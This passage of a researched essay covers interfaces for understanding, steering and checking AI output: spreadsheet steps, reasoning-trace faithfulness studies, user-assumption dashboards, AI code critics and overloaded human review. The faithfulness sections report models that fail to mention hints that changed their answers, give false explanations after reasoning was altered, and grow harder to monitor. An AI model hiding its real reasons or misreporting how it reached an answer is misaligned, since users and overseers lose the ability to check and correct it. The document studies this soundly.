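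### Which process the steps describe

Sherry's column came from two processes. Codex turned her request into a program, and the program turned the data into numbers. The steps describe only the second process. They show that the program counted "STS" but not why Codex chose that method, whether it considered another, or how likely it was to be wrong. Liu and colleagues say they are not trying to explain the model's output, although the steps turned out to partly explain it.

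This is enough for Sherry because only the program determines what appears in the column, so she can correct the result without knowing anything about Codex. The steps are also easier to rely on than a model's account of its own thinking, because the tool derives them from the program by fixed rules.

Terry and colleagues say the steps support all three kinds of alignment, because they show how the system interpreted the request, let the user change the method, and help the user understand the result. Liu and colleagues make a narrower claim. They describe their steps as a guide to asking for the same thing again, and distinguish them from a display of how the system understood a request. The difference matters when a step is correct but incomplete. "Count 'STS' from column 'Missions'" describes the calculation exactly, but Sherry still had to work out for herself that Codex had taken "mission"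 to mean a shuttle flight.

The approach is harder to apply to larger programs. Sherry's program needed two steps, but a TODO app might need hundreds, and a line-by-line restatement would be about as tiring to read as the code. A shorter version has to leave things out. If it says "save each task" without mentioning that the app sends the tasks to an outside company, the user won't see that step and so can't delete it.

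The skeletons that Golatkar and colleagues tested are one way to shorten the description. Their experiments resembled the second half of the round trip, and the results suggest that a model can reproduce much of a program's original behaviour from a description of its structure. But nobody in those experiments had to understand and correct a skeleton, which would be difficult for someone who can't program.

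### Pictures and page designs

An image generator makes each picture through a long series of small numerical changes to a grid of coloured dots, not through a program like Sherry's. Midjourney's "describe" command works backwards from an image. The user uploads a picture and receives four prompts that describe it, any of which they can edit and use to make a new picture. Terry and colleagues compare this with the spreadsheet steps because both can teach people how to word their requests. However, a prompt describes a picture far less completely than the steps describe a program. Many pictures would fit "a lighthouse at dusk", so someone who edits one word may get a new picture in which everything else has changed too.

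Developers could instead have the AI generate something that people can edit. *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI* (2023) argues that models should produce "semantic controls" in place of pixels or tokens, so that the user gets both a result and a tool for exploring alternatives. For example, a summary could come with buttons to make it longer or shorter, and the user could mark parts as important or unimportant before the model rewrote it.

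*Editable Visual Design* (2026) applies a similar idea to page layouts. Its agent builds a design from the same kinds of elements as a web page and keeps the text, pictures and background separate. The user can double-click on a heading to reword it or drag a picture to a new place without changing anything else. Given the same brief, GPT-image-2, an OpenAI image generator, returned a single flat image with garbled Chinese characters, which a user could not correct by retyping. That comparison covers only one brief and comes from the system's own developers, so it can't show which system is generally better.

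The system also saves a replay of the agent's work, including how it broke down the request, the prompts it wrote for pictures, its code changes and its final repairs. The system records this replay as the agent works, so the replay differs from a surrogate that a second procedure infers from the finished design. A record can include false starts and choices that the finished page doesn't reveal, such as an abandoned idea. A surrogate leaves these out, which may make it shorter and easier to edit. The replay can help a user trace why a picture is there before changing the picture itself.

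### When there is nothing to restate

Even the spreadsheet tool sometimes had no calculation to work backwards from. When one participant asked for a column showing each astronaut's average flight hours per mission, Codex wrote a program that just listed 23 numbers. The first three were right, but the fourth gave Thomas Akers, who spent 814 hours in space over four missions, an average of 407 hours instead of 203.5. Dividing each astronaut's listed hours by their listed missions shows that 10 of the 23 numbers were wrong.

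No restatement of that program could have exposed the mistakes, because its steps could only have amounted to "fill the column with these numbers". Codex had produced the numbers inside the network, which the tool's rules can't access. Liu and colleagues counted such output as a failure even when the numbers were correct, since a list can't be reused on another table. The participant got around the problem by asking for total hours divided by the number of missions, and Codex then wrote a calculation.

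Many uses of AI resemble the list of numbers more than the calculation. When a chatbot recommends a treatment, grades an essay or judges whether an email is rude, it usually answers without writing a program. Sometimes the user can ask for a method that a computer can run, as the participant did. A teacher could have a model write a marking scheme and apply it, but the model would still have to judge whether each essay met each criterion. The teacher could also ask the model to explain a grade, then edit its reasons. Even if the model then changed the grade, that wouldn't show that the original reasons had determined the first one.

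## Must an account of the AI's reasoning be accurate to be useful?

An account of how an AI reached its result can be useful as a control, an explanation, or both. It works as a control if editing it changes the output as the user expects, and as an explanation if it reflects what determined the output, a property researchers call faithfulness.

Suppose a model gives an essay a C and its comment cites thin evidence, when the real reason was that the essay was short. If the teacher edits the comment to say the evidence is good and the model then raises the grade to a B, the comment works as a control even though it was a false explanation. Now suppose the school has a tool that correctly measures how much each feature of an essay affects the grade, and it shows that length mattered most. That explanation is faithful, but editing it doesn't change the grade, just as editing LIME's formula doesn't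 change the bank's loan decisions.

### The text that reasoning models write

Many current AI systems use reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so changing the reasoning can change the answer. But the model does a great deal of computation to produce each piece, and nothing ensures that the written steps include everything that influenced the answer.

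Training doesn't necessarily fix faulty reasoning steps. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) points out that developers often reward or discourage a whole trace based on whether the final answer was right. This rewards faulty steps in traces that reach a correct answer.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two faithfulness studies from 2023, before reasoning models existed. Both used models that wrote out their steps when asked to. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested the reasoning as an explanation. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran something closer to a test of control. They cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it,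 then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the text varied considerably by task.

In 2025 Anthropic applied a version of Turpin's test to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If a model switched to C when it saw the hint, the hint presumably changed its answer, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. According to Young, Claude mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so users can't assume that longer reasoning is more complete.

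Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Among the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the share that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. For hints that appealed to an authority's opinion, the share across all models was 53.9%. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for the authority hints some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A model might mention the professor's opinion in its trace and then argue for C on other grounds, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as acknowledging the influence. Small differences in these rates are therefore weak evidence that one model acknowledges hints more often than another.

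Many users see only the final answer. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young looked at 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of them. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

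These tests only detect influences that the researchers planted, and a user doesn't know which influences to look for. An incomplete trace can still be informative, though, as Bowen Baker and colleagues have argued about monitoring models. If a trace shows that an agent has wrongly assumed the traveller wants to leave from LaGuardia, the traveller can correct the mistake even if the trace omits other parts of the reasoning.

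### Inserting a reason

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether changing a model's reasoning changes its answer and whether the model explains that answer accurately. The researchers gave three models 50 requests for lists, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were hostile (Einstein was human, and the writer hated humans) and others were mild (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). The model continued from the inserted text as if it had written it, and the researchers then asked why the item was missing.

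| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the expected item, hostile reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the expected item, mild reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Later explanations that gave the hostile reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Later explanations that gave the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

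The inserted text changed the lists dramatically, so editing the reasoning was a way to control the output. The models' later explanations were mostly false. For example, one model said it had left out Einstein because he overshadowed other deserving scientists. Likewise, when a teacher asks why a chatbot gave an essay a C, the chatbot writes a new explanation rather than reporting how it chose the grade.

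The share of explanations that gave the real reason may be somewhat higher than the table shows. Hao and colleagues counted an explanation only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also report 30,000 follow-up answers, as many as there were runs with an inserted reason, so the total seems to include runs in which the model had kept the item and had nothing to explain. Excluding those runs could raise DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% to as much as 63%, but it would hardly change Qwen3-8B's 1.0%.

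Editing reasoning doesn't always have such a strong effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) cites earlier findings that people can delete or rewrite many sentences in a trace with little effect on accuracy, while a few steps have a disproportionate influence on the answer. A user who corrects an unimportant sentence may see no change and wrongly conclude that the model ignores corrections. Editing could also fail if a model noticed the edit and behaved differently as a result. Napa, Singh and colleagues found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) that models were only slightly able to detect such edits and struggled to identify what had changed.

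Instructions about how to reason are less dependable than edits. On one benchmark, open-weight models followed such instructions in fewer than 25% of their reasoning traces, according to *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*.

### Letting users edit the steps

Interfaces for editing intermediate steps are older than reasoning models. *AI Chains* (2021) describes one that split a task, such as rewriting a peer review, into several requests to a language model. Users could correct the result of one step before it became the input to the next, so they knew what they were controlling.

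Newer tools do the same with a reasoning trace. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), the user corrects faulty steps and the model redoes the rest from the corrected version. *Co-FactChecker* (2026), a tool for expert fact-checkers, uses an expert's comments to edit the trace, and includes a mathematical argument that this works better than conversation. An edit can delete a faulty step, whereas a correction made in conversation leaves the step in the text, and models rarely retract what they have written. However, the argument assumes that the quality of the decision depends only on the facts and steps in the trace. It doesn't cover cases where the model follows a hint that the trace never mentions, because there is no step to delete.

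Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, tested whether people can use this kind of control. Their prototype, Hippo, uses a second model, GPT-4o, to arrange DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning as a tree of topics. The user can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part. Hippo also pauses with a question for the user when the reasoning depends on something only they know, such as their holiday budget. DeepSeek-R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

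Sixteen people used Hippo and a simpler interface that showed the reasoning as ordinary, editable text. They asked about personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline who didn't want help. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Ability to make sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 |
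| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 |

The first four differences were statistically significant, but the result for confidence was marginal (p = 0.049) and could easily be chance, since the researchers compared nine ratings. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether people made better decisions.

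People rarely changed the reasoning unless Hippo asked them a question. With the plain text, only four of the 16 participants typed in any experiences or opinions of their own. One participant knew that editing was possible but didn't know where to start. When Hippo asked, everyone responded, and many found the model's answers more personal. For example, after one participant mentioned that the friend in their dilemma tended to gaslight people, the answer suggested what to say if that happened. Adding such details is closer to answering a clarifying question than to correcting the model's logic, and it doesn't require a faithful account of the reasoning. However, one participant thought that a model that needed so much confirmation couldn't be very good.

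Hippo's explanations are less certain than its controls. When the user points to a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights the parts of the reasoning tree that GPT-4o judges to support it, but a step can support a sentence without having influenced it.

In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) suggest a lighter kind of control, in which a user would mark the part of the reasoning that is wrong, such as an assumption, a source or a missing consequence, instead of rejecting the whole answer. They have not yet tested the idea with users.

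### Showing the model's assumptions about its user

Another approach is to read the model's internal state instead of relying on its own words. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a panel beside a chatbot that shows what the model has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The team, which included Terry's co-author Martin Wattenberg, used Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. Users can change these attributes, for example by setting their gender to male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

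The dashboard relies on probes, simple formulas that predict a user's characteristic from the numbers inside the network. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of conversations in which a language model had played different kinds of users. To change an assumption, the system shifts the network's internal numbers in the direction a probe associates with older users, for example.

Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes on different parts of the conversation and tested how well each set could read and control the model's assumptions about the user. The reading test measured how often a probe identified the simulated user's characteristic. For the control test, they asked 30 questions per characteristic, shifted the model's assumptions in opposite directions, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers differed as expected.

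| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, probes for reading | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, probes for control | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Control success, probes for reading | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control success, probes for control | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probes that were better at reading were worse at control in all four cases. The differences are small, but they show that the best probe for displaying an assumption is not necessarily the best for controlling it. High reading accuracy also doesn't prove faithfulness, because a probe can find information in the network that had no effect on a particular answer. The control test is better evidence that the chatbot's assumptions about the user affect its answers. For example, when a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and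 connecting flights. When the researchers set its assumption about the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then tried the dashboard while asking for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns of conversation, it was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, though it was less accurate for women than for men. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had assumed he was a woman. Although the assumption was wrong, the dashboard reported it accurately, which is what he needed to correct the model.

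Changing the settings also exposed biases that a single answer would not have revealed. Another request, for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, produced an eight-day itinerary when the participant lowered the socioeconomic status. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. However, ten participants associated their trust in the chatbot with how accurately it had guessed who they were, and a correct guess about someone's age is weak evidence that the travel advice is good.

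The study used one old model and a small, highly educated group of people. The dashboard covers only four assumptions, which the researchers chose in advance. *VERS* (2026) tests a more flexible method, in which the system describes a model's internal state in ordinary text, and editing the text changes the state. Without an edit, the model began its next paragraph by expressing doubt 8.8% of the time at ordinary points in its reasoning. Editing the description to express doubt raised this to 35.1%, while a random change of the same size gave 6.5%. This is evidence of some control, but it doesn't establish that the original description was accurate.

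### When a simplified account is enough

Terry and colleagues point out that control often doesn't require low-level understanding. For much everyday use, an account of the AI's reasoning doesn't even have to be accurate. If a user changes "formal" to "warm" in a model's plan for a retirement toast and likes the new draft, it doesn't matter whether "formal" was what made the first draft stiff, because the user can judge the toast by reading it and ask for another if it's bad.

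Critics of post-hoc explanation, meaning an account that a separate method produces after the decision, worry that it can mislead people about how the decision was made. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should use interpretable models, whose own procedure people can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones. Suppose a model recommends that a court deny someone bail, and the explanation cites two missed court dates but omits the defendant's neighbourhood, which also weighed heavily. A judge who sees only the missed dates can't object to the use of the neighbourhood, and the defendant can't challenge it. Editing the explanation might make matters worse, because if the judge removed the missed dates and the recommendation changed, the explanation would seem accurate even though the neighbourhood was still affecting every decision.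 Plausible explanations can also lead people to trust a model more than they should.

Rudin rejects the objection that interpretable models have to perform worse. On some tasks, a general-purpose model can also produce an account that is faithful by design. In Faithful CoT, a method Young describes, a language model translates a question into a program, which then computes the answer. The spreadsheet tool's steps are accurate for the same reason. This approach doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be turned into a program, which include much of what people ask chatbots.

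Reasoning traces fall between the two kinds of account. The model writes them before the answer and they affect it, so they aren't post-hoc. But they can omit a decisive influence, so the objection about bail applies to them as well. Such omissions matter to a judge who has to justify a decision, but a person who edits a trace only to get a better toast can ignore them.

### AI that reasons like its users

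An accurate explanation of an AI's reasoning may still be hard to follow if that reasoning is unfamiliar. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* that in high-stakes settings, many people want an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that accurately conveys that reasoning. They call this cognitive alignment. An AI that reaches the same decisions as its user through different reasoning would not qualify.

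As evidence, they surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary systems. One reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person and explained itself accurately, one explained itself accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one couldn't explain how it reached its results. Respondents were to assume all three were equally accurate. A clear majority chose the human-like system in five of 16 areas, including moral advice, bail and military targeting. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, many had no preference. In questions about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, people ranked human-like reasoning they could understand but not change above unfamiliar reasoning they could understand and change. So at least in these cases, respondents cared more about how the AI reasoned than about being able to adjust it.

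The survey's wording may have favoured the human-like system, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are more appealing than "unfamiliar or foreign". The survey also assumed equal accuracy, which removed the strongest reason to choose something else. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy matters and that many tasks don't need cognitive alignment. They answer the objection about lost accuracy much as Rudin does, saying that a system that reasons like a person need not, in principle, be less accurate. They don't claim that such systems exist for most purposes, and they acknowledge that current language models often give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning.

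Building one would require knowing how people reason, which is harder than recording what they choose. Researchers often model people as adding up weighted factors, but when Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about moral decisions, many described using rules with cut-offs. People's stated reasons can also conflict with their choices. A hiring manager might say they value varied educational backgrounds but keep choosing graduates of elite universities. Keswani and colleagues want the system to follow reasoning that the user endorses, and suggest showing the manager the conflict and asking how to resolve it.

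How closely an AI's reasoning must match its user's depends on the kind of difference. In a study of military medics, participants were willing to delegate decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within professional limits. But those who ignored patients' group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured their own group. An AI that reasons like its user may also share the user's blind spots. Someone who needs a stand-in may want that similarity, but a doctor who wants a second opinion might learn more from a system that approaches the case differently, as long as its explanation is faithful and the doctor can follow it.

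## How can an interface help people check an AI's output?

People can often check an AI's result without knowing how the AI reached it. Someone who asks for a picture of a lighthouse at dusk can see at a glance whether they got one. Some results are much harder to check. Terry and colleagues cite the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to pack equal spheres, which the mathematician Thomas Hales proved partly by computer. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who after four years of work could not certify that the proof was correct.

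Hales and his collaborators later rewrote the proof in a formal language, and by 2014 a computer had checked every step. Mathematicians could then be confident that the proof was right, but the check didn't help anyone understand it. A tool that helps people verify an output may do little to help them understand it, and the reverse is also true.

### Why checking is hard

In *Co-audit*, a Microsoft Research paper, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) use "co-audit" to mean checking AI output with the help of a tool. They count any part of the output that doesn't match what the user intended as a mistake, so a summary that omits an important point is mistaken even if every sentence in it is true. Checking can also show users that they intended the wrong thing, as with the TODO app that deletes finished tasks.

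One obstacle is the volume of output. A model can write several hundred lines of code in seconds, and a competent programmer may need an hour to read them. Terry and colleagues note that people who compose music with AI also sometimes feel overwhelmed by how much it produces.

Users may also lack the expertise to check an output. In an early test, OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool that analyses data by writing and running programs, scored 104 out of 116 on a data science exam. A user would still need to know which answers were wrong, and one commentator thought that only an expert could have caught some of the tool's logical mistakes. Experience of checking other people's work is of limited help. A reader who knows a colleague's motives and habits can guess where their summary might go wrong, but an AI's mistakes follow different patterns and have no motive behind them.

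Some outputs also have no practical test. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it is correct, so a user usually has to try some inputs and hope that the program also works on the rest. An essay can't be tested this way, and a patient may learn whether a treatment plan was right only when it is too late to change it.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. Gordon and colleagues point out that a wrong spreadsheet formula may hardly matter in a rough exploration but could be disastrous if a company bases a major decision on it.

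### Running the result and watching it work

The most direct way to check a program is to run it. Someone who adds, edits and deletes a few tasks in a TODO app can verify those functions without reading any code. They still have to decide what to try, and they learn nothing about what they didn't try. Tests approved before the system writes the code also check only the cases they include.

The steps leading to a final result can also reveal a mistake that the result itself doesn't show. Live programming displays the values a program computes at each line and updates them whenever the programmer edits the code. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people judge code from an AI assistant. Eight people used an editor with live values. Nine used the same editor without them, so they had to press a button to run the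 code and add print commands to see any values. Fifteen of the 17 participants were students.

Both groups did the same two ten-minute tasks. Each task came with five AI-written programs to choose from, which were the same for both groups. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five programs did this correctly. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five programs were correct.

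| | With live values | Without live values |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs: people who accepted a wrong program | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| Dog table: people who ran out of time before they had judged the programs | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| Letter pairs: median share of time spent reading the suggestions | 25% | 37% |
| Dog table: median share of time spent reading the suggestions | 14% | 30% |

Only the difference in reading time on the dog table was statistically significant. On each task, a gap of three failures to none could easily be due to chance in groups this small (p = 0.206). The study gives only suggestive evidence for Ferdowsi and colleagues' conclusion that live values lead to more accurate judgements. Five of the nine people without live values failed at least one task, and nobody in the other group did.

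All three people who accepted a wrong program for the letter pairs had missed a tie. One never ran the program, and the other two ran only one of the five programs, on the example supplied. Its answer looked reasonable because it was one of the tied pairs. Five of the eight people with live values spotted the tie by noticing that two pairs had the same count. Only one person in the other group found it by looking at such values.

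Live values save people the work of choosing what to print, running the program again and matching each value to a line of code, but they don't show how to fix a mistake. People with live values reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration on the dog table, but not on the letter pairs, where much of the work was correcting a faulty program. The method also needs a complete program and a small example to run it on. A large program produces too many values to look through.

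Gordon and colleagues use spreadsheets as their main case. The plain-language steps in Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet tool similarly help people check the output, since they can show that a believable answer came from the wrong column.

### Tracing the output to its sources and to the request

When an output can't be tested by running it, an interface can link each claim to the document it came from. This saves readers from searching for the evidence, but they still have to read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim and whether the source is reliable.

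Links also can't show whether the answer fits the question. Some reports in Wen and colleagues' experiment were well sourced but off target, and a reader who checked every citation in one of them might have found nothing wrong.

If an answer has no sources, a system can compare several of the model's answers to the same question. ChatProtect, a chat tool that Gordon and colleagues describe, generates several versions of an answer and looks for contradictions between them. The user can then inspect individual sentences to see what the tool changed. This helps the user decide which sentences to check, but a mistake that the model makes every time produces no contradiction.

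An interface can also match parts of the output to parts of the request. Terry and colleagues, for example, suggest linking each object named in a prompt to its place in the picture. For a TODO app, the interface could list each requirement beside the code that handles it. The user could then easily spot an unmet requirement, but would still have to check that the linked code works. In principle, the list could also expose code that matches no requirement, such as the lines that send tasks to an outside company. This works better with a detailed specification, because if the request was just "Write a TODO app", most of the code would match nothing in particular.

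Some qualities of an output, such as its style, can't be linked to a specific location. Terry and colleagues suggest that when an artist asks PromptPaint to blend two painting styles, the system could also make one picture in each style, so that the artist can see what the blend should contain. If these pictures show that the model can't paint in one of the styles, rewording the request for a blend is unlikely to help.

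### Breaking a judgement into smaller ones

People find it hard to judge which of two long answers is better because they have to keep both in mind. DxHF, an interface described in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, divides the comparison into smaller ones. A language model extracts a list of factual claims from each answer. The interface then fades claims less relevant to the question and connects similar claims in the two answers with lines labeled by keyword. Readers can pick a keyword to see each answer's claims about it, or open the full text.

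An interface that uses a model to extract and compare the claims in two answers removes much of the work of finding where the answers differ. The reader still has to judge which claims are true, and relies on the model to extract them accurately. If the model leaves out a claim, the reader will miss it unless they go back to the full text.

Breaking a judgement into parts works best when the quality of the whole depends only on the quality of the parts. A proof's conclusion is right if every step follows from the ones before it, but an essay can consist of true claims and still argue badly. A novel is even harder to judge in parts. Terry and colleagues describe a proposal by Jan Leike and others in which a person would judge summaries of each character's story instead of reading the whole book. The person could learn from the summaries that a character's motives make no sense, but not whether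 the dialogue was any good. They would also need some reason to believe the summaries were accurate.

### Explaining the output to a particular reader

An explanation can make up for some of the expertise a user lacks if it suits them. Terry and colleagues expect a novice programmer to need more help with a piece of code than an expert. Similarly, Gordon and colleagues say a doctor and a patient would need different information to check the same medical recommendation.

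Readers also differ in confidence. When Michael Hilton introduced a code-writing model to his software engineering class, he saw confident students quickly accept or reject its suggestions, while less confident ones got stuck trying to make sense of bad code. An explanation that first points out the doubtful parts might help the less confident students more than one that explains every line.

An AI's explanation of its output also has to be checked. In Ferdowsi and colleagues' study, one of the wrong programs began with a comment that falsely described it as settling ties alphabetically. A participant gave the comments as a main reason for choosing that program. The people who most need an explanation are also the least able to notice that it is false. An interface can reduce this risk by attaching the explanation to something the reader can test, such as an example with a tie in it.

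Even accurate help may leave people with little understanding. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin with developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. The experiments tested AI assistance in general, so they don't show that explanations fail, but they suggest that a system should check whether readers can use what it has explained.

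### A second model as critic

Another approach is to have a second model look for problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to review code and comment on problems. To get difficult examples, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record what each bug was. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write the kind they preferred.

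The team compared reviews written by contractors alone, by the model alone, and by contractors who started from the model's comments. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The raters didn't know who or what had written the reviews.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred critiques by models to those by people 63% of the time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than the model's. These assisted contractors reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the model did, but more than unaided contractors. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering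 what the model had found.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without a critique, second reviewers lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers. Part of that gap arises because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading a critique may also make reviewers more likely to agree with it.

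These experiments used short pieces of code, and many of the bugs were planted. AI reviewers now comment on real projects, where their advice seems less valuable. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. Some of the ignored suggestions may have been correct but trivial. More than 95% of the AI comments concerned defects or possible improvements, whereas people also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and passed on knowledge.

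A critic saves people the work of finding possible problems, but they still have to work out which ones are real. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company with widespread access to AI. Of those who described how they responded to AI comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviewing (78%) and made it faster (68%). Yet people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. The survey can't show whether the tools contributed to this difficulty or overloaded reviewers were more likely to turn to AI.

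### When there is too much to read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened as AI output grew at a mid-sized software company. It analyses the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-authored.

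The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that received substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did. The company met its target in the tenth month, but it kept pace by having work bypass its human reviewers.

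There was little sign of damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and an AI-authored change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. Perhaps the code was good enough to need less scrutiny, or the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught. But both measures cover only the short term, and they miss serious incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues treat them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but problems could still be accumulating slowly.

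Reviewers themselves are less optimistic. Newman and colleagues asked people who had worked as developers before AI-written code became common whether they now had various experiences more or less often than before. The table leaves out those who reported no change.

| Experience when reviewing | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
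| The author could not explain or justify part of the change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The written description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions of changes have improved, presumably because AI tools now write many of them, but authors are less able to explain their own changes. One interviewee described a fix that solved the reported problem but would have changed how nearly everyone using the product viewed their email, which the team noticed only after accepting it. These are recollections from one company, and only about 9% of the people invited took part, but they are consistent with the records that He and colleagues analysed.

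*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the accepted changes people had made with AI to open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. The projects also approved AI-assisted changes from people with little stake in the code faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

An interface can help overloaded reviewers decide what to read by ranking the parts of a change. It could put a change to where a TODO app stores its data at the top and a new button colour at the bottom. In the survey, 25% of those who used AI for reviewing had it rank changes like this. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors revise a change with an AI reviewer before asking a colleague to review it, and He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Ranking reduces reading, but if the system wrongly labels a change as harmless,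 that change loses its last human check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that might help reviewers, including records of how AI contributed to a change, test logs and the author's reasons, and calls for research into which of them do.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that there will be too much AI output for people to oversee long before experts become unable to understand it. They propose testing the people as well as the output. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors would choose an important piece of work at an AI company and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they produced it, though no single person would have to know everything. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that work until they could explain it.

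Bodkin and colleagues justify this by claiming that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. That is too strong, because people can learn about a program by running it on well-chosen examples, and a computer can verify a proof that nobody fully understands. Their claim is more convincing when no one has thought of the right test, as with the fix to the email display. The audits are a proposal, and they would examine only a sample of the work. They could show whether a team generally understands what it accepts, but they could miss errors in changes outside the sample.

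## When does help with checking make people's judgement worse?

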